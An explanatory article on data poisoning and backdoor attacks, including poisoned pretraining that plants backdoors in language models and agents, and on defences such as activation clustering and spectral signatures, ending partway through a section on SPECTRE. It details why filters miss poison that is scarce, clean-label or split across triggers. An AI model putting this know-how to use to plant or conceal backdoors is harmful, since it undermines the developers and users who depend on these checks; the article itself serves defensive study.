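# Defences against poisoned training data, and why they struggle when the poison preserves the data distribution

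## Poisoned training data and where defences act

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who supplies some of them has some influence over what it learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on email spam filters followed in 2008. Developers now collect training data from crowd workers, customers and the public web, and there is more of it than anyone could read before training starts.

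Many defences assume that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in some property the defender can measure. They struggle when that property has nearly the same distribution in the poisoned examples as in the clean ones.

### A stop sign with a sticker

Suppose a company trains a neural network to read traffic signs from a car's camera. An attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labels them "speed limit". The network learns to read ordinary signs correctly, but it also learns to read a stop sign with this sticker as a speed limit sign. Anyone can then put the sticker on a real stop sign, and a car that relies on the network may drive through. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sticker is called its trigger.

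In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs and tested three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Their poisoned networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On signs without a sticker, the network poisoned with the yellow square averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

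A company that tested only average accuracy would have accepted the yellow-square network. But the averages hid a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, of between 3.6 and 12 percentage points in all three poisoned networks. A defender could have noticed this drop only by comparing against a clean network, which a company that has just trained its first model on untrusted data doesn't have.

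### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

An attacker might want to make the sign classifier less accurate overall rather than install a backdoor. NIST calls this an availability attack, and it is the easiest kind to notice because it lowers the ordinary accuracy figures. Another attacker might want to change the prediction on one chosen input, such as a particular photograph of the stop sign at one junction, with no sticker added. NIST calls this targeted poisoning, and testing will miss it unless the test set contains that photograph. A backdoor affects any input that contains the trigger, but the attacker normally has to present the trigger to the model after deployment. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

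Attackers also differ in how much of the process they control, and many results about defences depend on this. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) assume that the stop-sign attacker controls only data. This attacker can alter some fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but not the training process or the finished model. Examples include a dishonest crowd worker or a compromised data source. Some data-only attackers cannot choose the labels either. NIST points out that in malware detection, an attacker can submit files to the platforms that collect them, but antivirus engines assign the labels. The result is clean-label poison, which checking labels cannot detect because the labels are correct. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work.

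Gu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker. The company outsources training or downloads someone else's trained model, and the attacker may change the training settings or write the network's parameters by hand. An attacker who only contributes photographs cannot control how the defender trains on them, but one who runs the training can keep adjusting the network until a known filter cannot tell stickered stop signs from real speed-limit signs. A defence that fails against the stronger attacker may therefore still work against the weaker one, so a report of failure has to state which attacker it tested.

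An attacker with enough access to a model can plant a backdoor without poisoning its training data. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's researchers did this by modifying fewer than ten rarely active neurons, with no retraining. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Inspecting the training data would not reveal such a backdoor, and Microsoft advises comparing the model's parameters with those of the unmodified original.

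### What a defender can measure

A neural network turns a photograph into a prediction in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it:

a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

Here a_0 is the photograph, w_i and b_i are parameters learned in training, φ is a fixed non-linear function, and the numbers a_i are the layer's activations. The activations in a hidden layer, usually the last one, are the network's representation of the input. Defenders examine the last hidden layer because the network computes its final answer from that layer alone. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks that became active only when the sticker was present. This is encouraging for a defender, although Gu and colleagues had not tried to hide the sticker's traces inside the network.

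Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps. For each example, the algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the model's error on that example. The algorithm then averages the gradients over a batch and moves the parameters accordingly. The gradient from a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" shifts the parameters towards values that create the backdoor.

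Suppose the company has 10,000 training photographs, of which 1,000 are labelled "speed limit", and 50 of those are really stickered stop signs. The poison rate, ε, is the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Here it is 0.5% of the whole set but 5% of the speed-limit class, so a poison rate is only meaningful if we know which set it refers to. Clean accuracy is the trained network's accuracy on ordinary test signs. The attack success rate is how often the network shows the attacker's intended behaviour when tested for it, in this case the share of stickered stop signs that it classifies as speed limits. An attacker planting a backdoor wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high.

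Suppose the company now runs a filter over the speed-limit class. The filter removes 45 of the 50 poisoned photographs, a true positive rate of 90%, and 95 of the 950 clean ones, a false positive rate of 10%. About two thirds of the removed photographs were clean, and five poisoned ones are still in the set. The company can't tell from the true positive rate whether five are enough to keep the backdoor working, so it has to retrain the model and measure the attack success rate again.

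### Where a defence can act

The earliest chance to defend a model is before training, when a developer can restrict who contributes data, record where it came from, and check labels. A person looking at the photographs would spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit", which is why clean-label poison matters. One early automatic check, which NIST calls Region of Non-Interest, excludes an example if adding it to the training set lowers the model's accuracy. This makes sense against an availability attack, but Chen and colleagues argue that such methods cannot work against backdoors, because the defender has no test images containing the trigger and so never sees the harm. These methods also require far too much retraining to be practical for deep networks.

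A defender can instead train on the untrusted data and use the resulting network, which may contain a backdoor, to detect the poison. The defender runs the training photographs back through the network, examines their representations class by class, removes photographs whose representations look out of place, and trains again. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both work this way. They assume latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean examples of the same class are separated in the network's representations.

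Filtering can also use the gradients computed during training. Sever, the main method of this kind, removes examples whose gradients are unusually large in a direction they share. It doesn't assume anything about how the network represents a trigger such as a sticker, but it works only if the poison detectably affects the gradients.

Defences can act last when many contributions are combined into one result. In federated learning, for instance, participants train on their own data and send only parameter updates to a central server, which averages them. A defender can also train many models on different parts of the data and let them vote. In both cases, robust aggregation replaces the plain average or vote with a rule that limits a minority's influence on the result, even if nobody identifies the minority.

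Few defenders can use all of these. The company in Gu and colleagues' scenario receives a finished network from an outside trainer and never sees the poisoned photographs, so it cannot filter them. For defenders who hold the data, NIST judges that removing suspicious examples works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the training set, and less well against stealthy poison. Recent work on language models suggests that this fraction can be very small.

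### How little poison a language model needs

Large language models first learn from huge quantities of public text, in a stage called pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish text that ends up in this training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, so attacks would get harder as models grew and trained on more text.

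In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant across the model sizes they tested. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It did not take hold with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of all training tokens (words or pieces of words).

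In this experiment, Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, roughly its unpredictability, rather than by the percentage of prompts on which the attack worked. They took a rise of 50 as a sign of noticeable damage, and saw rises above 200. In smaller experiments they measured an attack success rate for two other backdoors, one that switched the model's language from English to German and one, planted in fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests. In those experiments too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

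These figures make filtering difficult. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 poisoned documents supplied about 420,000. A filter with a false positive rate of just 1% would discard about 2.6 billion tokens of clean text. Catching 60% of the poisoned documents should have been enough, since that would leave 100, and 100 failed to poison the model. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant 2,500 documents, and the filter would then have to catch 96% of them to leave 100.

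In its own account of the study, Anthropic cautions that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data. This advantage shrinks if the attacker can guess how the defender will inspect the data.

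A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested a more harmful backdoor, which made an agent download and run a script of the attacker's choosing. The study trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer. The attacker controlled only the poison, which made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and all later training used clean data. At the 0.1% rate, the attack success rate was roughly 92% for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

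That figure depends on a generous way of counting. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the malicious command. The final agent's success rate was 92.7% on this count and 50.9% per response. Hu and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair as an estimate of the danger, but the per-response rate is better for comparison with attack success rates elsewhere. The success rate also depended heavily on the trigger. Both figures are for an ordinary-looking file path that the user's own request contains, so the attacker need not supply any input after deployment, contrary to NIST's general description. With a rare string that the attacker has to insert, the rates were only 10.5% on the generous count and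 1.8% per response.

The poisoning did not show in normal use. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on ordinary command-line requests. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The two studies together do not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% rate amounts to about 100 million tokens of poison, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare-string trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts by the generous count, in a single training run. Their main runs all used the same amount of text, so they cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training set grows.

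Documents in ordinary prose, with no fixed format for a filter to search for, produced the 92.7%, while documents that imitated chat transcripts, which are much more conspicuous, reached 3.2% with the same trigger and poison rate. This comparison should worry defenders most. NIST describes a trade-off in which more effective poison is easier to detect, but here the less conspicuous poison was also far more effective. However, Hu and colleagues measured only the attack. They argue that the prose would get past a filter, but they did not test it against one.

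## Activation clustering

A network with the sticker backdoor classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign as "speed limit", but it uses features of speed-limit signs for the real sign and features of stop signs together with the sticker for the poisoned one. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the network's activations and designed activation clustering to find it. The defender divides the activations of each class into two groups and decides whether one is poison. This doesn't require data already known to be clean, and as far as Chen and colleagues knew, no earlier method could detect backdoor poison without such data.

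### Dividing a class in two

The defender trains a network on all the suspect data, runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues detected poison better with this layer alone than with earlier layers included. They suggest that early layers respond to simple features, which have little to do with poison and only add noise.

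The defender then sorts the activations by class, so a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" ends up among real speed-limit signs. A large network can have hundreds of thousands of activations per photograph. With so many dimensions, distances are a poor guide to which examples are similar, so grouping by distance becomes unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore reduce each photograph's activations to ten numbers using independent component analysis, which looks for directions in the data that vary independently of one another. This worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Reducing to six or fourteen numbers gave roughly the same results as ten.

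The next step is k-means clustering with k = 2. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In doing so it reduces the quantity

W = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

where x is an example's ten numbers, μ(x) is the centre of its cluster, and the sum runs over all the examples in the class. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy.

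K-means divides every class into two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still needs a rule for deciding whether either cluster is poisoned.

### Deciding whether a cluster is poison

Exclusionary reclassification takes the most computation of the three rules that Chen and colleagues propose. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let l be the number of examples assigned to their given label, and p the number assigned to the most common other class. If l/p is below a threshold (1 by default), the defender treats the cluster as poison. The new network never learned the backdoor from the excluded photographs, so it should classify stickered stop signs as stop signs. The defender can therefore also identify which class the poison came from.

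Comparing cluster sizes takes much less computation because it needs no retraining. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, k-means put poisoned examples in a different cluster from clean ones more than 99% of the time, while clean classes tended to split roughly evenly. A defender who believes that an attacker can control at most p% of a class can therefore treat any cluster with less than p% of the class as poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) puts this limit between 0 and 30% of the class.

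The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be its mean distance to the other examples in its own cluster, and b its mean distance to the examples in the nearest other cluster. The example's score, as scikit-learn's *silhouette_score* defines it, is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the class's score is the average over all its examples. It runs from −1 to 1. If examples are on average 4 units from their own cluster and 5 from the other, s is 0.2. If the second distance is only 4.4, s is about 0.09, and the division into two clusters means little. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Above the threshold, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison, on the assumption that the attacker controls less than half the class.

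A person can also check a suspect cluster before deleting it. Chen and colleagues averaged the images in each cluster of the speed-limit class, and the average for the poisoned cluster was recognisably a stop sign with a note on it. For text, they extracted the main topics of each cluster. In a poisoned set of film reviews, the attacker's signature came first in both topics of the smaller cluster, which also included words such as "good" and "fun" that are out of place in negative reviews.

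### A class of 1,000 photographs

Suppose the speed-limit class contains 1,000 photographs, 150 of which are stickered stop signs. Suppose also that k-means separates them almost perfectly, so the smaller cluster contains 149 poisoned photographs and 2 clean ones.

For exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network without these 151 photographs. If it classifies 140 of them as stop signs, 3 as speed limits and 8 as other signs, the score is 3/140, or about 0.02. This is far below 1, so the defender correctly identifies the cluster as poison. The cluster makes up 15.1% of the class, so a size limit of 20% would also catch it, but a limit of 15% would miss it. The defender therefore has to set the limit above the true poison rate without knowing that rate. The silhouette score is harder to predict. With 15% of the class poisoned, Chen and colleagues measured scores from 0.10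 to 0.33 on MNIST. A score of 0.21, which two of their classes had, would be enough to flag the cluster.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 photographs are poisoned. The clustering itself is likely to fail, and the formula for W explains why. Splitting a class of n examples into groups of n₁ and n₂, with centres a distance D apart, reduces W by

(n₁n₂ / n) D²

Separating 150 poisoned photographs from 850 clean ones reduces W by 127.5D², but separating 10 from 990 reduces it by only 9.9D². If the class has a bell-shaped spread with standard deviation σ in some direction unrelated to the poison, the alternative of cutting the class in half across that direction reduces W by about 637σ². Separating the poison reduces W more only if D is greater than about 2.2σ with 150 poisoned photographs, or about 8σ with 10. Independent component analysis normally rescales the data, which changes these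 distances, but a small group still has to be much further away than a large one.

If the poison is closer than that, k-means might produce clusters of 520 and 480, with all ten poisoned photographs in the smaller one. A network trained without those 480 might classify 455 of them as speed limits, 12 as stop signs and 13 as other signs. The cluster passes with a score of about 38, and it also passes on size, at 48% of the class. The silhouette score will probably be as low as a clean class's. The ten poisoned photographs are among the 12 classified as stop signs, but exclusionary reclassification scores the cluster as a whole, so the defender keeps all ten.

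### Repairing the network

Once the defender has found the poison, they can delete it and retrain the network from scratch, but Chen and colleagues propose a faster method. The defender gives the poisoned photographs their correct label, "stop sign", and continues training the existing network on those photographs alone. The network then learns to ignore the sticker.

In an MNIST network trained on 33% poison, this repair reduced the error rate for each digit from between 31% and 35% to between 0% and 1.6%, measured on a mixture of clean and poisoned test images. It took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data set. The repair requires knowing the correct class, and it cannot help against clean-label poison, whose labels are already correct.

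### Tests with plenty of poison

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class. Activation clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw images. A filter that removes nothing would be 90% accurate, which is better than clustering the raw images. The F1 score is more informative than accuracy because it combines the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned. It was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for raw images. This is good evidence that the network's representations separated the poison, since the raw images did not.

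Activation clustering also found all the poison, with no false positives, in the LISA traffic-sign data when poison made up 15% or 33% of a class. It did the same for Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, where 10% of the negative class was poison. Chen and colleagues could not test traffic signs at 10% or below, because those amounts of poison did not create a backdoor in their network.

A class can also contain natural groups that k-means might separate instead of the poison. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. They also poisoned the warning-sign class, which includes signs as varied as pedestrian crossings and merging lanes, with stop signs and speed-limit signs. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in every case. They reason that the network must still distinguish a real 4 from a real 7, so its representation of a poisoned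 4 stays close to those of real 4s, but it never has to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label.

### Where the decision rules fail

Chen and colleagues applied all three rules to clean and poisoned versions of ten classes. Even in these favourable tests, the two rules that need less computation made mistakes. Exclusionary reclassification judged every version correctly. Its highest score for a poisoned cluster was 0.13, and its lowest for a clean one was 3.54.

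No silhouette threshold works for all ten classes. Two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, while three clean classes scored 0.11. A threshold of 0.12 misses those two poisoned classes, and a threshold of 0.15 also misses the poisoned speed-limit class, which scored 0.13. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 falsely flags the three clean classes and still misses the poisoned warning-sign class, which scored 0.09, the same as its clean version. Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than their clean versions, but this one did not, at least to two decimal places. They recommend using trusted clean data, where available, to set the threshold, but that would not have helped here.

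Cluster size has a similar problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two clean MNIST classes split 70/30, while the poisoned warning-sign class split 71/29. To separate them, a defender would need a size limit between 29% and 30%. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), a later study of attacks on this kind of defence, removed any cluster smaller than 35% of its class. That limit would have removed 30% of each of the two clean MNIST classes.

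Some software combines the two rules that need less computation. By default, trojanvision's *training_filtering* applies the 35% limit only when the silhouette score is above 0.1. With Chen and colleagues' figures, this would leave one of the two clean classes intact but still discard 30% of the other and miss the poisoned warning signs.

Chen and colleagues concluded that exclusionary reclassification was the best automatic rule. Yet neither trojanvision nor BackdoorBench, a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, lists it as an option for activation clustering. When a comparison reports that activation clustering failed, the cause may therefore be a low-compute rule applied to good clusters.

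### Enough poison to work, too little to cluster

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) ruled out this explanation in their tests by giving activation clustering an oracle that always chose the cluster with the higher share of poison, so the rule for choosing a cluster could not be the cause. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 clean training examples per class. The attack's trigger was a single changed pixel, and the filter removed 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker had planted.

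With 500 poisoned examples in the class, the filter removed 375 of them. In tests with fewer poisoned examples, it removed 54 of 250, 11 of 125 and 2 of 62. When Hayase and colleagues repeated the 500-example test on nine other pairs of classes, the filter removed fewer each time, between 179 and 355.

The filter removed 375 of 500 poisoned examples, but the attack success rate after retraining fell only from 94% to 82%. With 125 poisoned examples, the attack success rate rose after filtering, from 63% to 84%. More than 90% of the examples removed in that test were clean, so the poison's share of the class barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.3%. The rise in attack success may just be chance variation between training runs.

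These figures show that an attacker can use enough poison to create a backdoor but too little for k-means to find. The gap was wider for a clean-label attack in the same study. With 500 poisoned examples, activation clustering found all of them in each of the attack's three versions. But in one version, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with only 62 poisoned examples, and activation clustering found just 5 of them. Those 62 examples were 1.2% of the class, close to the 10 photographs in 1,000 of the earlier example.

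Hayase and colleagues used PCA instead of independent component analysis, and deeper networks than Chen and colleagues used on MNIST, so this was not an exact replication. But PCA is a common choice for activation clustering, and BackdoorBench uses it too.

Dividing the poison among several triggers also makes it harder to find. The filter found only 204 of 500 poisoned examples when they were divided among three single-pixel triggers. Chen and colleagues claimed that their method was robust to multiple backdoors, but their tests combined only a few sources of poison. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) reports failures for every defence it tested against several attacks at once, including activation clustering.

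### What the method assumes

Activation clustering assumes that the network uses different features for poisoned and clean examples of the same class. Chen and colleagues' argument for this works best when the poison comes from another class, as a stop sign with a sticker does. Clean-label poison comes from the class it is labelled with, so there is no other source class for its activations to resemble. Exclusionary reclassification is also likely to fail, because a network trained without the poison should usually give these examples their stated label, which is correct, and the defender will take the cluster for clean.

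The size and silhouette rules also assume that poison is a minority of its class. If an attacker controls more than half of the class, the smaller cluster is the clean one, and the defender deletes it. Exclusionary reclassification can avoid this mistake if the defender tests both clusters.

The method also needs class labels to divide the data before clustering, and enough poison in a class to form a cluster. Large language models learn from text without such labels, and even with labels, the clusters may not separate poisoned examples from clean ones. For models of program code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports that only 0.3% of the examples in the smallest cluster were poisoned.

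Chen and colleagues considered whether an attacker could defeat the first assumption by making poison that activates the network as clean examples do. They thought this would be hard for an attacker who controls only the data, because the poison would have to work for whatever network and training settings the defender chose. An attacker could disguise the training examples with small, calculated changes, but the backdoor might then fail on new inputs. The attacker could make similar changes to each input after deployment, but a simple sticker would no longer be enough. They concluded that, at first glance, "there is no obvious way to circumvent the defense in the same threat ...", but called for further work. Other researchers have since designed adaptive attacks for this purpose.

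### Density-based clustering

Several later methods still cluster representations but don't fix the number of clusters at two. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that k-means can fail on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel, and that Xiang and colleagues improved the results with a Gaussian mixture model that chooses the number of clusters automatically. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) tested 12 to 10,000 clusters. As the number rose, the filter removed less clean data but also less poison.

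*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) changed both the clustering and the decision rule. Its method, CCA-UD, reduces each example's representation to two numbers, then applies DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds crowded regions. DBSCAN treats an example as the core of a cluster if at least 20 examples, including itself, lie within a fixed distance of it, and joins cores that are within that distance of each other. A class can have any number of clusters, of very different sizes. CCA-UD treats the few examples that belong to no cluster as poisoned.

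To judge a cluster, the defender returns to the full representations and computes

β = (mean of the cluster) − (mean of trusted clean examples of the same class)

β should be small for a cluster of ordinary speed-limit signs, but should contain the sticker's features for a cluster of stickered stop signs. The defender adds β to the representations of trusted clean examples from all the other classes and has the network classify the results. If the share classified as "speed limit" reaches a chosen threshold, the defender treats the cluster as poison. This test can also work for clean-label poison, because subtracting the class's ordinary features leaves the trigger's features, whichever class the poisoned photograph came from.

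Guo and colleagues compared CCA-UD with activation clustering on MNIST, with a small pixel pattern as the trigger. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each method found. The figures for false labels are averages over ten target classes, while those for clean-label poison cover only the three to five classes in which the attack worked.

| Poison rate (share of the class) | Activation clustering, false labels | CCA-UD, false labels | Activation clustering, clean-label | CCA-UD, clean-label |
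|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 91% | – | – |
| 5.0% | 10% | 99% | – | – |
| 9.6% | 40% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 13.4% | 79% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 18.6% | 99% | 100% | 38% | 98% |
| 25.8% | 99% | 100% | 93% | 99% |
| 35.9% | 0% | 100% | 32% | 99% |
| 55.0% | 0% | 100% | – | – |

The two zeros at the bottom of the activation-clustering column for false labels have different causes. At 35.9%, k-means separated the poison almost perfectly, but the poisoned cluster was larger than the size limit, so it wasn't flagged. Exclusionary reclassification would probably have caught it. At 55%, the poison was the larger cluster, so no size limit could have flagged it while accepting the clean cluster. At 2.5%, the clustering itself failed, since a cluster containing only the poison would have been small enough to flag.

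The 40% result at a poison rate of 9.6% contrasts with Chen and colleagues' nearly perfect result at 10% on the same digits, but the two aren't directly comparable because the networks and decision rules were different. In Guo and colleagues' test, activation clustering removed almost no clean examples, which suggests that it found nearly all the poison in some target classes and none in others. A defender who checks the method on only a few classes could easily misjudge how well it works.

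CCA-UD therefore works with much less poison, with a poisoned majority and with clean-label attacks, but it requires trusted clean examples of every class, which Chen and colleagues had set out to avoid. On MNIST it also removed about 5% of the clean examples, because Guo and colleagues set its threshold to give that false positive rate. On a more varied set of face photographs, with three triggers at once, it found 99.7% of the poison and removed only 0.6% of the clean examples in the poisoned classes.

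All of these tests used more than ten poisoned examples. A rate of 2.5% in an MNIST class of 6,000 clean images is about 150 poisoned images, and the smallest number in the traffic-sign tests was about 60. Ten poisoned photographs are too few to form their own cluster when DBSCAN needs 20 points to form a core. If they lie far from everything else, DBSCAN leaves them out of every cluster and CCA-UD removes them. If they lie close to the real speed-limit signs, DBSCAN includes them in a clean cluster, where they have little effect on β and stay in the training set.

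## Spectral signatures and robust covariance

Activation clustering needs enough poison in a class to form a cluster. The spectral-signature method, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), instead ranks every example in a class by its distance from the class average along a single direction. The defender then removes the highest-ranked examples.

### Ranking a class along one direction

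As in activation clustering, the defender starts from the representations of one class, such as the 1,000 photographs labelled "speed limit". Subtracting the class average from each representation leaves a table with one row per photograph and one column per activation. The defender then computes the table's top singular vector, v, which is the direction in which the rows vary most. Each photograph's score is

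τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

where r_i is its representation and r̄ is the class average. The defender removes the highest scorers, does the same for every other class, and retrains from scratch on the rest. This requires no trusted clean data, but it does require an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The defender removes 1.5 times that number from each class.

Tran and colleagues expected the poison to stand out because a trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training should amplify it in the network's representations. The same calculation on the raw images did not find the poison. Scoring representations more simply, by length or by projection onto a random direction, left substantial overlap between clean and poisoned images.

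### Why a few examples can stretch a class

Suppose a share ε of the class is poison, and the average poisoned representation lies a distance D from the average clean one. Along the line between the two averages, the variance of the whole class is

(ordinary variance) + ε(1 − ε)D²

The extra term arises because the class average stays close to the clean examples. The poisoned examples lie about (1 − ε)D away from it, and variance grows with the square of that distance, so a few distant examples can add a lot to the variance.

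For example, let the ordinary variance be 1 in every direction and D be 12. With 50 poisoned photographs in 1,000, the variance along the line rises from 1 to about 7.8, so v points towards the poison. A typical poisoned photograph scores about 130, while few clean ones score above 10. With 10 poisoned photographs, the variance rises to just 2.4.

### How far apart the averages must be

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the ranking works. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean examples, and of the poisoned ones, in any direction. If ε is below one half and

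D² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then there is a cut-off along v that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples exceed, and that fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples fall below. At a poison rate of 5% of the class, D must be at least √120 σ, or about 11σ. At 1% it must be at least √600 σ, or about 24.5σ. These figures assume unlimited data. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10, which raises the distances to about 14σ and 32σ.

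The guarantee therefore weakens as poison gets rarer. If an attacker plants a quarter as much poison, the proof requires twice the distance, but the network will not necessarily place the rarer poison any further away.

However, this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method often works without meeting it. For two attacks, Tran and colleagues report how far the poison moved the class average and how much the clean images varied. Assuming 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, which fits the reported variances, these figures imply that the clean and poisoned averages were only about 4σ apart in one attack and 5.6σ in the other. The proof would require about 8σ. The variance formula gives a more realistic threshold. The vector v should point mostly towards the poison once ε(1 − ε)D² is well above σ². These quantities are equal when D is about 3.5σ for these attacks, 4.6σ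 at a 5% poison rate and 10σ at 1%. This distance also doubles when the poison rate falls to a quarter of its previous value.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, which they call 5% and 10% poison. They tested 18 backdoors at each rate, with small marks as triggers. The attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9% before filtering, and between 0% and 8.3% after filtering and retraining. The highest rates after retraining came from a pair of classes that a clean network already confused about 8% of the time. No retrained network's rate was more than 1.5 percentage points above a clean network's. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

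In its worst test, the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, even though the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the training set. In tests with 500 poisoned images, the filter never left more than seven.

Tran and colleagues tested whether poison is harder to detect in a varied class, whose clean examples already spread widely. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added cars with a trigger. The filter found every poisoned car in all eight tests. This is strong evidence that the method tolerates some natural variety, although cats and dogs may not differ much in the directions that separate them from cars.

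### Too much poison, and too little

The proof requires poison to be a minority of its class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. All the poison was aimed at one class, so it made up about 9%, 33% and 50% of that class. Tamang measured the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one. As the poison rate rose, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811, then to 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. At the 10% poison rate, the attack success rate was 97.2%.

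Tamang does not explain the collapse, but the geometry suggests a cause. When poison is exactly half the class, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. Both groups are then D/2 away from it and differ only in which side they are on, and squaring the projection removes that difference.

The earlier fall, from 0.934 to 0.811, is probably weak evidence about the method, because Tamang converted scores to ranks within each class before comparing them across classes. If a third of a class is poison, some of that poison must rank only two thirds of the way up the class, below many clean examples of other classes. Even a method that ranked all the poison above all the clean examples in each class would then score only about 0.85.

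Too little poison is the more likely problem in practice. When Hayase and colleagues ran the plain method against their single-pixel trigger, it found 471 of 500 poisoned images, but only 103 of 250 and none of 125. The method's success also depended on which classes the attacker chose. With 500 poisoned images and nine other pairs of classes, the attack success rate after filtering ranged from 0.1% to 99.4% and was below 5% for only three pairs.

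Hayase and colleagues traced these failures to how the clean data are spread. Suppose that the representations of real speed-limit signs have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because the camera was at different distances, but only 1 in the direction that registers the sticker. If 10 poisoned photographs in 1,000 lie 20 units away in the sticker direction, they raise its variance from 1 to about 5. The variance in the camera-distance direction is 100, so the vector v follows camera distance and the scores barely reflect the sticker. A defender who checked the sticker direction would easily detect the poisoned photographs, because they lie 20 standard deviations from the real signs.

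### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to find that direction. It estimates the covariance of the clean examples, which describes how much they vary in every direction, and rescales the class so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in all of them. This rescaling is known as whitening:

z_i = Σ̂^(−1/2) (r_i − μ̂)

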